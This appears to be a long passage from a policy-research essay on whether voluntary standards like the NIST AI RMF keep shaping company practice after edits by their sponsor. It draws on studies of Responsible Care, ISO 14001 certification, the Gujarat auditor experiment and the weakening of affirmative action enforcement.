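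A written standard can prompt practices that go well beyond its text. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), Edelman traced the personnel practices of 52 organisations and found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s made arbitrary treatment of staff look illegitimate in general. Employers responded by introducing formal grievance procedures for non-union employees, although the mandates did not directly require them. Deleting a provision does little to weaken a practice that never depended on it.

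Dobbin adds that a weak and vague government can have surprisingly strong effects. Officials leave the terms of compliance unclear, so companies spend heavily on working out their own solutions. Managers also learn to justify those solutions as good business, because the government seems unsure of its authority. By the time the sponsor loses interest, the specialists already have a business argument for keeping them. Dobbin traced this pattern in the history of corporate equal opportunity offices.

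The AI RMF leaves even more for the company to decide than civil rights law does, so the lender's own staff largely designed its bias test. If NIST deleted Measure 2.11, the head of the team could still argue that the test finds good customers whom the model wrongly refuses and helps the lender comply with state law. If NIST renamed the measure, the team might protect the test by calling it an accuracy check. If NIST added to the framework, the team would have more work and perhaps a larger budget.

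The explanation works only where the specialists have some power. A company can quickly dissolve a small team, and senior managers may not accept the team's other arguments once it can no longer cite NIST. Specialists may also defend a routine that does little good. Edelman regarded many of the offices and procedures as symbols of compliance, so their survival does not show that employees were treated more fairly.

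Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, address this second problem. They argue that growing demands for accountability and transparency press organisations to align policy and practice in more and more areas. This leaves less room for policy–practice decoupling, but it does not prevent means–ends decoupling. Suppose the lender compares approval rates every quarter, but its advertising rarely reaches one group of creditworthy people. The test will never detect this problem because it covers only people who apply, so whether it outlives Measure 2.11 makes no difference to the people the advertising misses.

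### Adoption as a signal to buyers

Economists have looked more closely at what outsiders can learn from a company's decision to adopt a standard. An investor that buys loans from the lender cannot watch the staff test the credit model. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, analysed a similar problem, in which an employer cannot observe how productive an applicant is. In the paper's main example, some applicants produce 1 and others produce 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold y* and 1 to everyone else.

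A less productive person gets 2 − y* by studying up to the threshold y* and 1 by not studying, so they don't study if y* is above 1. A more productive person gets 2 − y*/2 by studying, so they study if y* is below 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, only the more productive people study, and the employer's belief about education turns out to be right. Education works as a signal even if it teaches nothing useful, because more productive people can get it more easily.

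Any threshold in that range will work, so buyers and sellers settle what counts as proof partly by convention. A political edit can therefore have an effect even if it changes no one's costs. If investors stopped treating the AI RMF as a sign of care, they might ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead, and lenders would follow.

King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, examined whether certificates work this way, using data on 7,899 American factories and ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. They expected suppliers to seek a certificate when buyers had trouble checking on them, and the results broadly matched. Suppliers were more likely to certify if their potential buyers were far away or abroad, or if they had a continuing relationship with a buyer that might tempt them to let standards slip.

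But certified factories tended to produce more toxic waste than others, after allowing for size and industry. They were also more likely to have a working environmental management system, and factories with such systems tended to improve. Buyers could therefore take the certificate as a sign that a supplier was running a system, but not that it was cleaner than its rivals. King and colleagues also warn against equating certification with adoption, because many factories had run these systems before they could be certified under ISO 14001.

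On this account, the lender's practice lasts as long as buyers care about it and can check it. Deleting a topic from the standard matters if buyers also remove the question about it from their own forms, while renaming it matters only until they learn the new name. An audited claim may show that the lender tests for bias, but an unaudited one may not, and neither shows that the lender is fairer than its competitors.

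### An invented example with numbers

This example uses invented figures to show how the value of a claim, the cost of the work and the risk of exposure interact. Suppose a lender gains 10 units of money a year from claiming to follow the AI RMF. Adopting it only on paper costs 1. Really adopting it costs 4 for a careful lender, which already has good records and trained staff, and 12 for a careless one. A lender that adopts it only on paper has a probability p of being exposed, which would cost it 20.

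| Choice | Careful lender's expected gain | Careless lender's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| No adoption | 0 | 0 |
| Adoption on paper | 10 − 1 − 20p = 9 − 20p | 10 − 1 − 20p = 9 − 20p |
| Real adoption | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 12 = −2 |

The careful lender prefers paper if 9 − 20p is greater than 6, which means p is below 0.15. The careless lender never gains from real adoption, and it prefers paper to nothing as long as p is below 0.45. There are then three possibilities:

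- If p is below 0.15, both lenders adopt on paper.
- If p is between 0.15 and 0.45, the careful lender adopts in earnest and the careless one adopts on paper.
- If p is above 0.45, the careful lender adopts in earnest and the careless one stays out.

Buyers can rely on the claim only when p is above 0.45. When p is between 0.15 and 0.45, both lenders make the claim but only one does the work.

If a political edit cuts the value of the claim from 10 to 3, a careful lender starting afresh would lose 1 by adopting in earnest (3 − 4 = −1). Adopting on paper would gain it 2 − 20p, so it would do that if p is below 0.10 and otherwise do nothing.

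A careful lender that adopted before the edit has already spent 3 on choosing metrics, cleaning data and training staff, and now pays only a running cost of 1. Continuing gains it 3 − 1 = 2, which is more than it would gain by stopping (0) or, if there is any risk of exposure, by switching to paper (2 − 20p). It therefore keeps its practice in place after an edit that deters the newcomer.

The edit would also lead some companies to withdraw false claims. If p is 0.3, the careless lender gained 3 from its false claim before the edit and would lose 4 afterwards, so it withdraws the claim. If fewer companies cite the AI RMF after the edit, most of those that stopped could therefore be companies that had never done the work.

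These results depend on the assumptions, some of which may not hold. When the established lender replaces its credit model, it may have to pay the set-up cost again, and it would then stop for the same reason that the newcomer never started. The practice could therefore end years after the edit, during what looked like a purely technical change. The newcomer is also assumed to plan only one year ahead. Over two years it would lose 1 and then gain 2, so real adoption would still be its best choice if the yearly risk of exposure were above 0.075.

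The findings on ISO 14001 also cast doubt on the assumption that only careful companies gain from doing the work. Suppose that before the edit, real testing would also save the careless lender 5 by catching bad lending decisions, while the careful lender makes too few of them to save anything. The careless lender then gains 10 − 12 + 5 = 3 from real adoption, which is more than it gains from paper adoption once p is above 0.30. Above that value, both lenders test their models, so the claim correctly indicates that a test exists but not which lender is better. This is close to what King and colleagues found among factories.

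### Rival predictions

The model can also represent parts of the other explanations. In Meyer and Rowan's account, p is close to zero because outsiders prefer not to inspect. Specialists like those Edelman and Dobbin studied keep the running cost down and make it awkward for managers to stop the practice. But the model treats a company as a single decision-maker that compares costs, and the sociologists doubt that companies usually work that way.

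A renaming does little to show which explanation is right, because under all four the words can change while the work stays the same. A deletion is a better test, but only at companies that were actually doing the work beforehand. If such a lender kept testing for bias after NIST deleted Measure 2.11, the reason could be its own needs, its specialists or its buyers. Later events would help show which. If the testing ended when the model-risk team left, the specialists had probably kept it going. If it ended when investors stopped asking about it, the investors probably had.

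| Explanation | Deletion | Renaming | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | The passage leaves the company's policy and the work stays as it was | New titles appear quickly and the work stays as it was | New committees and policies appear, but decisions do not change |
| Need first, convention later | Companies with a need continue, while those that followed convention stop if their peers do | Companies that follow convention copy the wording of their peers | Companies with the problem act first, and others wait until the practice is normal |
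| In-house specialists | Staff keep the practice and defend it on other grounds | Staff relabel the practice to protect it | Staff turn the new text into detailed routines |
| Signal to buyers | Established practice lasts while buyers value it, and fewer newcomers start | Little changes once buyers know the new name | Companies do the work if buyers reward it and can check it |

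## Statistical and experimental studies of earlier management standards

Whether a deletion matters depends first on whether companies that adopt a standard do the work it describes. Researchers have studied this most closely in pollution control, where they can compare what a company signed with the toxic chemicals its factories released, which the US government has collected yearly reports on since 1987. The two programmes they have studied most are management standards, like the AI RMF: Responsible Care, run by the American chemical industry, and ISO 14001, the environmental standard that King and colleagues examined.

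None of these studies examines a sponsor deleting part of a standard. They are indirectly relevant because if a standard never changed what its adopters did, deleting a passage from it would leave no one worse off.

### Responsible Care and the companies that joined it

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, launched Responsible Care in October 1989. Public opinion had turned against chemical companies during the 1980s, above all after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. All members of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes described processes and let each company set its own targets. One code called for continuing reductions in waste without saying how large they should be, so a company could have met it by using less office paper. One of the association's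 board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and the association did not expel any of them for falling short.

The first large statistical test, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of these companies took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

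Members were larger, better known and more concentrated on chemicals than non-members, and they polluted more than their size and line of business would predict. Because of this selection effect, comparing the two groups in a single year gives only weak evidence about the programme. King and Lenox therefore compared how fast the groups improved. Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation between companies was 0.8. The difference was small but statistically significant.

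Members' slower improvement could still reflect some lasting difference between them and non-members, so King and Lenox also ran a fixed-effects model, which in effect compares each company with itself before and after it joined or left the programme. The estimate remained negative but was no longer statistically significant, partly because so few companies changed status. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had failed to speed up its members' progress than that it had slowed them down.

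King and Lenox also found that the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the period, and that progress became faster after 1990, but mainly outside the programme. The yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by about 2 among members. They suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn the attention of campaigners and other outsiders to non-members. If so, the programme helped to reduce non-members' emissions, and comparing them with members would make it look less effective than it was. Inspectors may have shifted their attention too. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that participants had fewer planned inspections than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones.

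### Correcting for who joins

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) covered a longer period and treated selection differently. It used data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies. On average, plants whose owners took part in Responsible Care emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants whose owners did not. Pollution across all the plants in the sample fell by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of that decline.

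Gamper-Rabindran and Finger correct for this with instrumental variables, which means finding something that makes a company more likely to join but has no other connection with pollution at the plant in question. They relied on the fact that companies join as a whole, while pollution happens plant by plant. For example, a company might have one plant in New Jersey, where local regulators are pressing it to clean up, and another in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey may make membership more attractive, because the company will have to do some of the work anyway. If the company joins, the Louisiana plant becomes a member too, though nobody in Louisiana has asked it to change. If membership itself reduces pollution, plants brought in this way should become cleaner than similar plants outside the programme.

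The method fails if the New Jersey engineers develop a cleaner process and the company copies it in Louisiana, because the pressure in New Jersey then affects the Louisiana plant by a route other than participation in Responsible Care. The method also cannot cover companies with only one plant, so for the full sample the two researchers used other instruments, including whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Prior membership is a reasonable instrument because companies had joined the association for lobbying and public relations, but long-standing members may differ from newcomers in ways that affect pollution.

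*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, used a smaller sample of 2,735 plants and measured air pollution per employee. A simple regression associated membership with about 20% more pollution. After correcting for the kind of company that joined, which explained most of the apparent harm, the estimate was only 3% to 5% and could have been zero. The draft and the published paper disagree about whether membership made pollution worse, probably partly because they used different samples and measures. Neither found an average reduction, and even the most favourable end of the draft's confidence interval was a cut of only 2%.

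The same two researchers did find that Responsible Care substantially reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years. Using instrumental variables, it estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with non-members that had similar measured characteristics, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Matching can account only for differences that the researchers can measure, while instrumental variables can also account for hidden ones if the instruments are sound.

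One plausible reason a programme would reduce accidents but not pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. The company therefore has more reason of its own to follow the safety codes than the pollution code. Similarly, a lender has more reason of its own to monitor its default forecasts than to monitor which applicants it wrongly refuses.

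### A rewrite that added outside checks

In 2002 the trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced a substantial rewrite of the programme, which had lost much of its distinctiveness. Government rules covered 13% of the original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to a draft paper, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). The association replaced the codes with a management system and made outside certification compulsory. From 2005, accredited auditors would visit each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and every member had to complete the first round by the end of 2007. The association modelled the certification on ISO 14001 and let companies obtain both certificates through a single audit.

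In this case, a sponsor changed a voluntary management standard while companies were using it, and researchers could measure emissions before and after the change. The sponsor was an industry body rather than a government, and it added to the standard, but few other cases are as close to that of the AI RMF.

The published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. The researchers used a difference-in-differences comparison, which takes the change at member plants after 2005 and subtracts the change over the same years at plants outside the programme. This subtraction removes anything that affected the whole industry, such as a recession or a new law. They also used instrumental variables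 to deal with selection, and the result held under several sets of assumptions.

The 2013 draft shows why such comparisons need care. In its simplest comparison, the emissions gap between members and non-members narrowed after certification by about 58,000 pounds per plant, a statistically significant change. But the two groups' emissions fell by about the same percentage. An example with invented figures shows how both can be true.

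| | Before | After | Fall in units | Fall in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member plant | 200 | 150 | 50 | 25% |
| Other plant | 100 | 75 | 25 | 25% |

The member plant cuts 25 more units because it had more to cut, so certification seems to have an effect when the change is measured in units but not when it is measured in percentages. The draft did find signs of a larger fall at certified plants in 2009 and 2010, so the effect may have been delayed, though those years also followed a deep recession.

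Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied the same kind of comparison to 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents either. This is compatible with the earlier finding that membership reduced accidents, because members may already have made the improvements that paid for themselves. Auditors would then have found the procedures in place and had little to add.

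These results don't fit well with the idea that company practice will follow when a sponsor rewrites a framework. Members did have to set up management systems and pass audits, but the average effect on what the programme was supposed to improve was too small to detect. In decoupling terms, outside audits may have narrowed the gap between policy and practice without narrowing the gap between means and ends.

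### Better results for ISO 14001

The evidence on ISO 14001 is more favourable. A plant seeking the certificate reviews its environmental effects, draws up a plan, assigns responsibilities and sets up a way to correct problems. The standard does not set a required level of emissions. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, compared certified and uncertified plants among more than 3,000 that American law treats as major sources of air pollution. Certified plants reduced their emissions more, even after the researchers accounted for each plant's earlier emissions and legal record and for the possibility that cleaner or dirtier plants were more likely to seek a certificate.

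*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a companion article by Potoski and Prakash from the same year, examines compliance with the law at 3,709 plants, of which only 151 had a certificate by the end of 2001. The first model estimated how likely each plant was to seek certification, using its size, past violations, number of inspections and the education of people living nearby. The second estimated the share of 2000 and 2001 that each plant spent in violation of air pollution rules, using the first model's results to correct for selection.

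Potoski and Prakash estimate that certified plants spent about 7 percentage points less of their time in violation, or roughly 25 days a year. On average, certified plants were in violation 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a gap of only four days, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the statistical correction. The correction uses a plant's past emissions as its instrument, on the argument that American air rules mostly specify equipment and procedures rather than quantities. This seems defensible, though regulators could still watch heavy polluters more closely. Potoski and Prakash report that their results do not depend on this instrument.

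Coglianese's *Environmental Soft Law as a Governance Strategy* grew partly out of a 2020 workshop on the governance of AI. Coglianese considers Potoski and Prakash's work perhaps the best on the subject but still finds the effects underwhelming. In the book they published a year after their study, certified plants were in compliance for one more week a year and performed at most about three percentiles better than others on toxic emissions. Some of even this improvement may reflect better paperwork rather than less pollution, because a management system helps a plant submit its paperwork on time, which reduces violations, and keep better accounts of the releases it reports.

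Other researchers have reached different conclusions about the same standard. King and colleagues, for example, found that certified factories tended to be dirtier than the rest. Some studies thus find that the standard modestly reduces pollution and others do not, whereas the other programme either had no effect on pollution or made it worse.

Several differences between the two programs might explain their different results. Potoski and Prakash point to outside audits, which certified plants faced from the beginning but Responsible Care members did not. This was a natural explanation in 2005, but it looks weaker now that Responsible Care has added very similar audits without a visible effect. Audits may help only where the plant intends to do the work the standard requires.

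I think the way companies joined is a better explanation. A chemical company that wanted the trade association's lobbying had to accept Responsible Care for all its plants. A plant manager had to choose ISO 14001 specifically, and pay between $25,000 and more than $100,000 for the system and the first audit. The rewards also differed. A good reputation for the chemical industry benefits even members that do nothing, and the association could pursue it through advertising as well as through cleaner plants. An ISO certificate distinguishes a plant from its neighbours, so the plant has more reason to protect what the certificate stands for.

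The AI RMF resembles ISO 14001 in that nobody has to adopt it to obtain something else, but it lacks ISO 14001's cost. A company can announce that it follows NIST by adding a paragraph to its website, and the announcement distinguishes it from very few competitors.

### Real and paper adoption among certified companies

The average effect of certification can hide large differences between plants. If half of the certified plants implement a standard and improve while the other half only file documents, a study of all of them will find a modest effect that describes neither group. Certified American plants vary widely in how they implement ISO 14001. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared plants that had implemented the standard thoroughly with plants that had done so poorly, although auditors had given both groups the same certificate.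 They found better environmental performance among the thorough plants.

This helps explain why studies of certification disagree, since each sample will contain a different mix of plants. It also raises a second selection problem, because plants that implement a standard thoroughly may have better managers, who would have reduced pollution anyway.

Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, surveyed Chinese companies certified to ISO 9000, a standard for managing product quality. The companies chose how seriously to apply the standard according to what their customers wanted, how closely the customers checked, and whether they expected to lose business if they were caught. China is a good place to study this because many of these companies sold to distant foreign buyers who could not easily visit. But the companies reported their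 own behavior, and a company that applies a standard only on paper has some reason not to admit it.

In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, Boiral (2007) noted that few researchers had examined how organisations integrate the standard, and did so through case studies of nine certified organisations in Canada. Much of what they did was ceremonial, intended to show auditors and other outsiders that they conformed, and daily work was often only loosely connected to the documents. Yet some practices did improve. The sample is too small to establish how common either outcome is, but it shows that both can occur among certified organisations, sometimes within the same one.

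Regulators matter as well as customers. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised the federal environmental regulator to look for and report their own violations. Plants were more likely to keep this promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor legal record were less likely to keep it.

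The first two findings are compatible because surveillance and threats work at different moments. A plant that promises to police itself to avoid a threatened penalty gets what it wanted as soon as the regulator accepts the promise, while a plant that volunteers and is still inspected afterward has a reason to keep going. This distinction could matter for AI companies because a frontier developer that signs an agreement to avoid something worse is more like the first plant than the second.

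The finding about poor records fits less well with the work on ISO 14001. Potoski and Prakash found a slightly smaller benefit when they looked only at plants with perfect records (0.065, compared with 0.077 for all plants), which suggests that past offenders gained the most. Perhaps outside audits help offenders in a way that a promise alone does not. The difference between the estimates is small, though, so it is weak evidence.

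### The audit experiment in Gujarat

All the studies so far have to correct for selection statistically, and readers must decide whether to believe the correction. A randomised experiment avoids this problem because a lottery, not the company, decides who gets the treatment. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment of this kind, run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

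Gujarat already required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, who measured their air and water pollution. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client. The regulator could rarely detect a false reading. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system.

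| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed fee |
| Who checked the readings | Nobody, as a rule | Independent staff, who repeated a random sample |
| What the auditor's pay depended on | Keeping the client | In the second year, partly on accuracy |

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent technical staff to measure the same chimneys and drains soon after the auditors' visits. Under the usual system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, while the true levels were often well above it. In 29% of cases, auditors reported that a plant met the limit for particulates, but the second measurement showed that it did not.

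Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Many auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly when the fund paid them than when the plant did, so the reform did not merely attract more honest auditors.

A later survey, separate from the audits, found that plants in the reformed group had also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. The largest reductions came from the plants that had polluted most, which also had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate figures.

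The experiment introduced several changes together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. Repeating some of the readings might have been enough, or it might have achieved little as long as the plant could still dismiss the auditor. The audits were also compulsory, and the results went to a regulator that could close a plant. An honest audit report about a voluntary standard may not reach anyone with that kind of power. The lender's auditor could report truthfully that the credit model disadvantages one group, and the lender could ignore the report.

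Within those limits, the experiment offers an explanation for the disappointing results of certification in the chemical industry. The auditors there came from accredited firms, but their business depended on the companies they audited. ISO 14001 prohibits some conflicts of interest, such as auditors selling consulting to companies seeking their certification, and accreditation bodies observe auditors at work. But, as Coglianese points out, audit results need not be public, and a company that fails can correct the faults and still be certified. Nobody has shown that false reports explain why Responsible Care's certificates had no measurable effect. The standard does not require any particular level of emissions, which would be a sufficient reason by itself.

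### Applying the results to AI

The finding about auditors probably carries over best to AI. Auditors have an incentive to please a paying client whatever they measure, and this applies to a company that certifies a lender under ISO/IEC 42001 as much as to the outside auditors called for in the Accord. Repeating a random sample of the work might even be easier in AI. A second engineer in Gujarat had to reach the chimney before conditions changed, but a second tester can rerun the lender's bias test on the same applications and model version, and should get almost exactly the same result. The lender would have to give the tester access to both, and it can refuse under a voluntary framework.

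Selection bias is likely to be at least as serious a problem. The studies of Responsible Care show that a programme can attract companies with more to hide, while voluntary certificates may attract well-run ones, so the direction of the error is hard to guess. If banks that cite the AI RMF test their models more often than others, the reason may only be that large banks with strict regulators do more of both. A study could conceivably use an instrument like the one for chemical plants. For example, a multinational bank might adopt the framework everywhere because of pressure on its mortgage business, which could help researchers estimate the framework's effect on its credit card models. No such study of AI companies seems to exist.

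The comparison with pollution fails on measurement, because AI risk is harder to measure. The researchers in Gujarat could send staff to measure pollution at the chimney. The American emissions studies used a register, created by law for another purpose, in which thousands of plants reported more than two hundred chemicals in the same way. Even so, the American researchers argued about how to weigh one chemical against another and how to allow for a plant's output. King and Lenox warn that in many industries an investigation like theirs "would be almost impossible". *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that management systems need reliable measures of performance to serve as policy instruments.

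AI has no such register for most of its harms. The lender's approval gap can be measured, but other lenders may calculate it differently or not at all, and few would publish it. Counting the people a chatbot has misled is harder still. Catastrophic misuse presents a difficulty similar to that of industrial disasters, which King and Lenox left out of their measure because they are too rare to reveal much about any one company. Measurement is also harder when a framework lets every company choose its own priorities. Coglianese notes that under ISO 14001 one plant may try to save water and another to reduce hazardous waste, so no single measure captures what the standard is meant to achieve. Similarly, one lender may use the AI RMF to reduce bias and another to protect privacy.

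Poor measurement can also favor companies that report or test less. King and Lenox considered whether members of Responsible Care looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully, and could partly allow for this by following the same plants over time. The problem is more serious in AI, because often nobody knows about a harm until a company looks for it. A lender that stopped testing after NIST's edit would have a clean record, unlike one that tests every quarter and finds many approval gaps.

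Finally, statistical studies need a large sample of companies. There are enough deployers, if researchers could obtain their data, but too few frontier developers. Six companies signed the Accord, and they differ in size, products and relations with the government, so no regression could separate the effect of signing from everything else that happened to them that year. Evidence about these companies has to come from comparing what they publish with what they do.

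## Historical cases in which a sponsor withdrew or rewrote a programme

The best-documented case of an American government turning against its own workplace programme is affirmative action at federal contractors. Researchers have yearly staffing figures for thousands of workplaces from before and after the reversal. Contractors were legally required to take part, so they risked more by ignoring the programme than a lender risks by ignoring NIST's AI RMF. But like the AI RMF, the programme set out a process for companies to run and left most of the content to them.

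### Affirmative action loses its enforcers

Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965, required companies with federal contracts to take active steps against discrimination. A 1971 order required contractors above a certain size to write a yearly plan in which they counted their minority and female staff, compared the numbers with the qualified people available nearby, and set goals with a timetable. From 1978 a single office in the Department of Labor, the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, checked this work through compliance reviews. Its officials examined a workplace's staffing figures and personnel procedures and negotiated changes. They could also seek back pay for workers or, very rarely, bar a company from federal contracts.

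The Reagan administration wanted to rewrite the rules. A 1982 proposal would have cut the number of companies required to submit plans from about 16,800 to about 4,100, and the cabinet debated dropping numerical goals altogether. Both attempts failed, according to *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (Kalev and Dobbin, 2006), so the text stayed much the same, but officials enforced it far less.

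| Enforcement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Companies barred from federal contracts | 13 (fiscal years 1977–80) | 4 (fiscal years 1981–85) |
| People who received back pay | 4,336 (1980) | 499 (1986) |
| Violations that led to a conciliation agreement | 49% (1980) | 33% (1985) |

Leonard's *The Impact of Affirmative Action Regulation and Equal Employment Law* (1990) reports that the number of reviews doubled over the same period without any increase in staff or budget, because officials did more of the work from their desks and carried out fewer thorough audits. The number of reviews alone would have made enforcement appear to be getting stricter.

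Reagan's officials kept the existing text but stopped enforcing it, which is nearly the reverse of what is happening to the AI RMF, where the 2025 order changes text that nobody ever enforced. The Reagan case can still help to show whether a practice needs its sponsor's support once companies have built it into their routines.

### The practices survive under another name

Many corporate affirmative action practices outlasted government enforcement. Kelly and Dobbin (1998), in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, attribute this to specialists hired by companies in the 1970s, who defended the programmes after the government lost interest.

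*Inventing Equal Opportunity* (Dobbin, 2009) describes two ways in which specialists justified equal opportunity practices on business grounds. Some practices, such as advertising every open job internally, had no visible connection with civil rights law. Specialists argued that these made good use of staff, which was easy to believe because personnel managers had recommended most of them for that reason in the 1950s. Other programmes were plainly about equal opportunity, so the specialists renamed them "diversity management" and presented them as a way to get the best out of a changing workforce. Many managers eventually forgot that the practices had anything to do with the law.

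This supports the theory that professionals defend the routines they run. But employers still faced legal pressure, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination and employees could sue. Dobbin considers such lawsuits the main legal risk for contractors and other companies alike. In 1983, a personnel manager could no longer use the threat of a federal inspection to persuade the chief executive, but could still use the threat of a lawsuit. The case therefore shows that the practices survived the loss of one source of pressure while another remained.

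The contractors' duty to write an affirmative action plan had also been only loosely linked to practice from the start. In Kalev and Dobbin's survey, 7% of the workplaces that should have written one never did, while 20% of those that had never held a federal contract wrote one.

### Did the results survive too?

Leonard compared 68,690 workplaces, with more than 16 million employees, in 1974 and 1980. The share of Black employees rose faster at contractors than elsewhere:

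| Share of all employees | Contractors, 1974 | Contractors, 1980 | Others, 1974 | Others, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 5.8% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| Black women | 3.0% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 5.9% |

After allowing for differences in size, growth, region and industry, Leonard estimated that the contractor programme had added 0.84% a year to the growth of Black men's employment at contractors and 2.13% a year to the growth of Black women's.

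Between 1980 and 1984 this advantage reversed, and Black employment grew more slowly at contractors than at other companies. Leonard illustrates the change with a workplace whose total staff grows by 10%. Before 1980, the number of Black men employed there would typically have grown by 17% if it was a contractor and by 12% if it was not. After 1980 the figures were 10% and 11%. Contractors seemed to be returning to "a growth path they had been forced off". Leonard found this discouraging, because supporters had hoped that employers who hired Black workers would lose their prejudices and keep hiring them without pressure.

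Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, studied a different kind of change and reached almost the opposite conclusion. Companies regularly win and lose federal contracts, mostly for commercial reasons, and have to write affirmative action plans only while they hold one. Miller used government staffing records from 1978 to 2004 to follow 36,030 workplaces that became contractors and later stopped being contractors. Before their first contract, the Black share of their staff followed the same trend as at workplaces that never had one. It then rose by about 0.8 percentage points over five years, from an average of roughly 14%.

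After these workplaces lost their contracts, the Black share rose by about another 0.8 points over five years. In the main estimates, the pace fell from 0.32 to 0.17 points a year, still close to the pace after the first contract. In a smaller sample of workplaces that Miller could observe every year, the rise hardly slowed.

Miller found no difference in persistence between employers that later won another contract and those that did not. This suggests that these employers were not just keeping up appearances in the hope of another contract, at least if they had some idea of their chances. Losing a contract did affect workplaces, which grew as they became contractors and shrank as they stopped, but the Black share of their workers did not fall back in the same way.

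Miller favours the explanation that the duty led employers to invest in better ways of choosing staff. They trained personnel specialists, developed job tests, and built contacts with schools and employment agencies. Like the lender that has already paid its set-up costs, such an employer has little reason to stop. But Miller's evidence for this is only suggestive. Employers may also have changed their minds about Black applicants, or Black employees may have made a workplace more attractive to others.

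### Reconciling the two findings

The studies disagree partly because they compare different groups of companies. Leonard compared current contractors with companies that had no current contract, some of which had been contractors before. If the duty's effect persists after a contract ends, these former contractors raise the comparison group's average.

Suppose the Black share of employees rises by 0.2 percentage points a year at every employer that has ever held a contract, and not at all at the rest. If half of the employers without a current contract used to have one, the average rise among employers without a current contract is 0.1 points a year. Comparing them with current contractors would show half of the true effect, even though no employer has reversed its practices.

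Miller's general criticism of the earlier research is a good one, but it cannot fully explain Leonard's result. Former contractors in the other group can shrink the gap between the two groups, but they can make it negative, as Leonard found, only if they improve faster than current contractors. Former contractors also existed in the 1970s, so their presence does not easily explain a sudden change around 1980, and some current contractors probably did slow down.

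Both findings could be right if they describe different employers. Miller's main sample excludes workplaces that were already contractors when they first appeared in the records, and about half of it is retail businesses. Leonard's contractors included many that had been under the duty for years. An established contractor may have made the easy changes in the 1970s and then made little further effort once officials stopped pressing, while a company that first took on the duty in 1985 still had those changes to make.

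Kalev and Dobbin's study of 814 workplaces from 1971 to 2002 offers some support for this. Companies that had their first compliance review in the 1970s had more white women, Black women and Black men in management as a result, and the effect lasted into the 1990s. A first review in the 1980s or 1990s had less effect. Kalev and Dobbin think the early reviews permanently changed how companies hired and promoted, and that the quick reviews of the Reagan years did not. Lawsuits had a weaker effect that stayed about the same throughout, which they attribute to a president being able to redirect an agency much faster than the courts.

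So an early contractor could keep most of its gains but make further gains more slowly than its competitors. This would fit all three studies, but none tests it directly. Kalev and Dobbin studied only managers, while the other two studies covered all staff.

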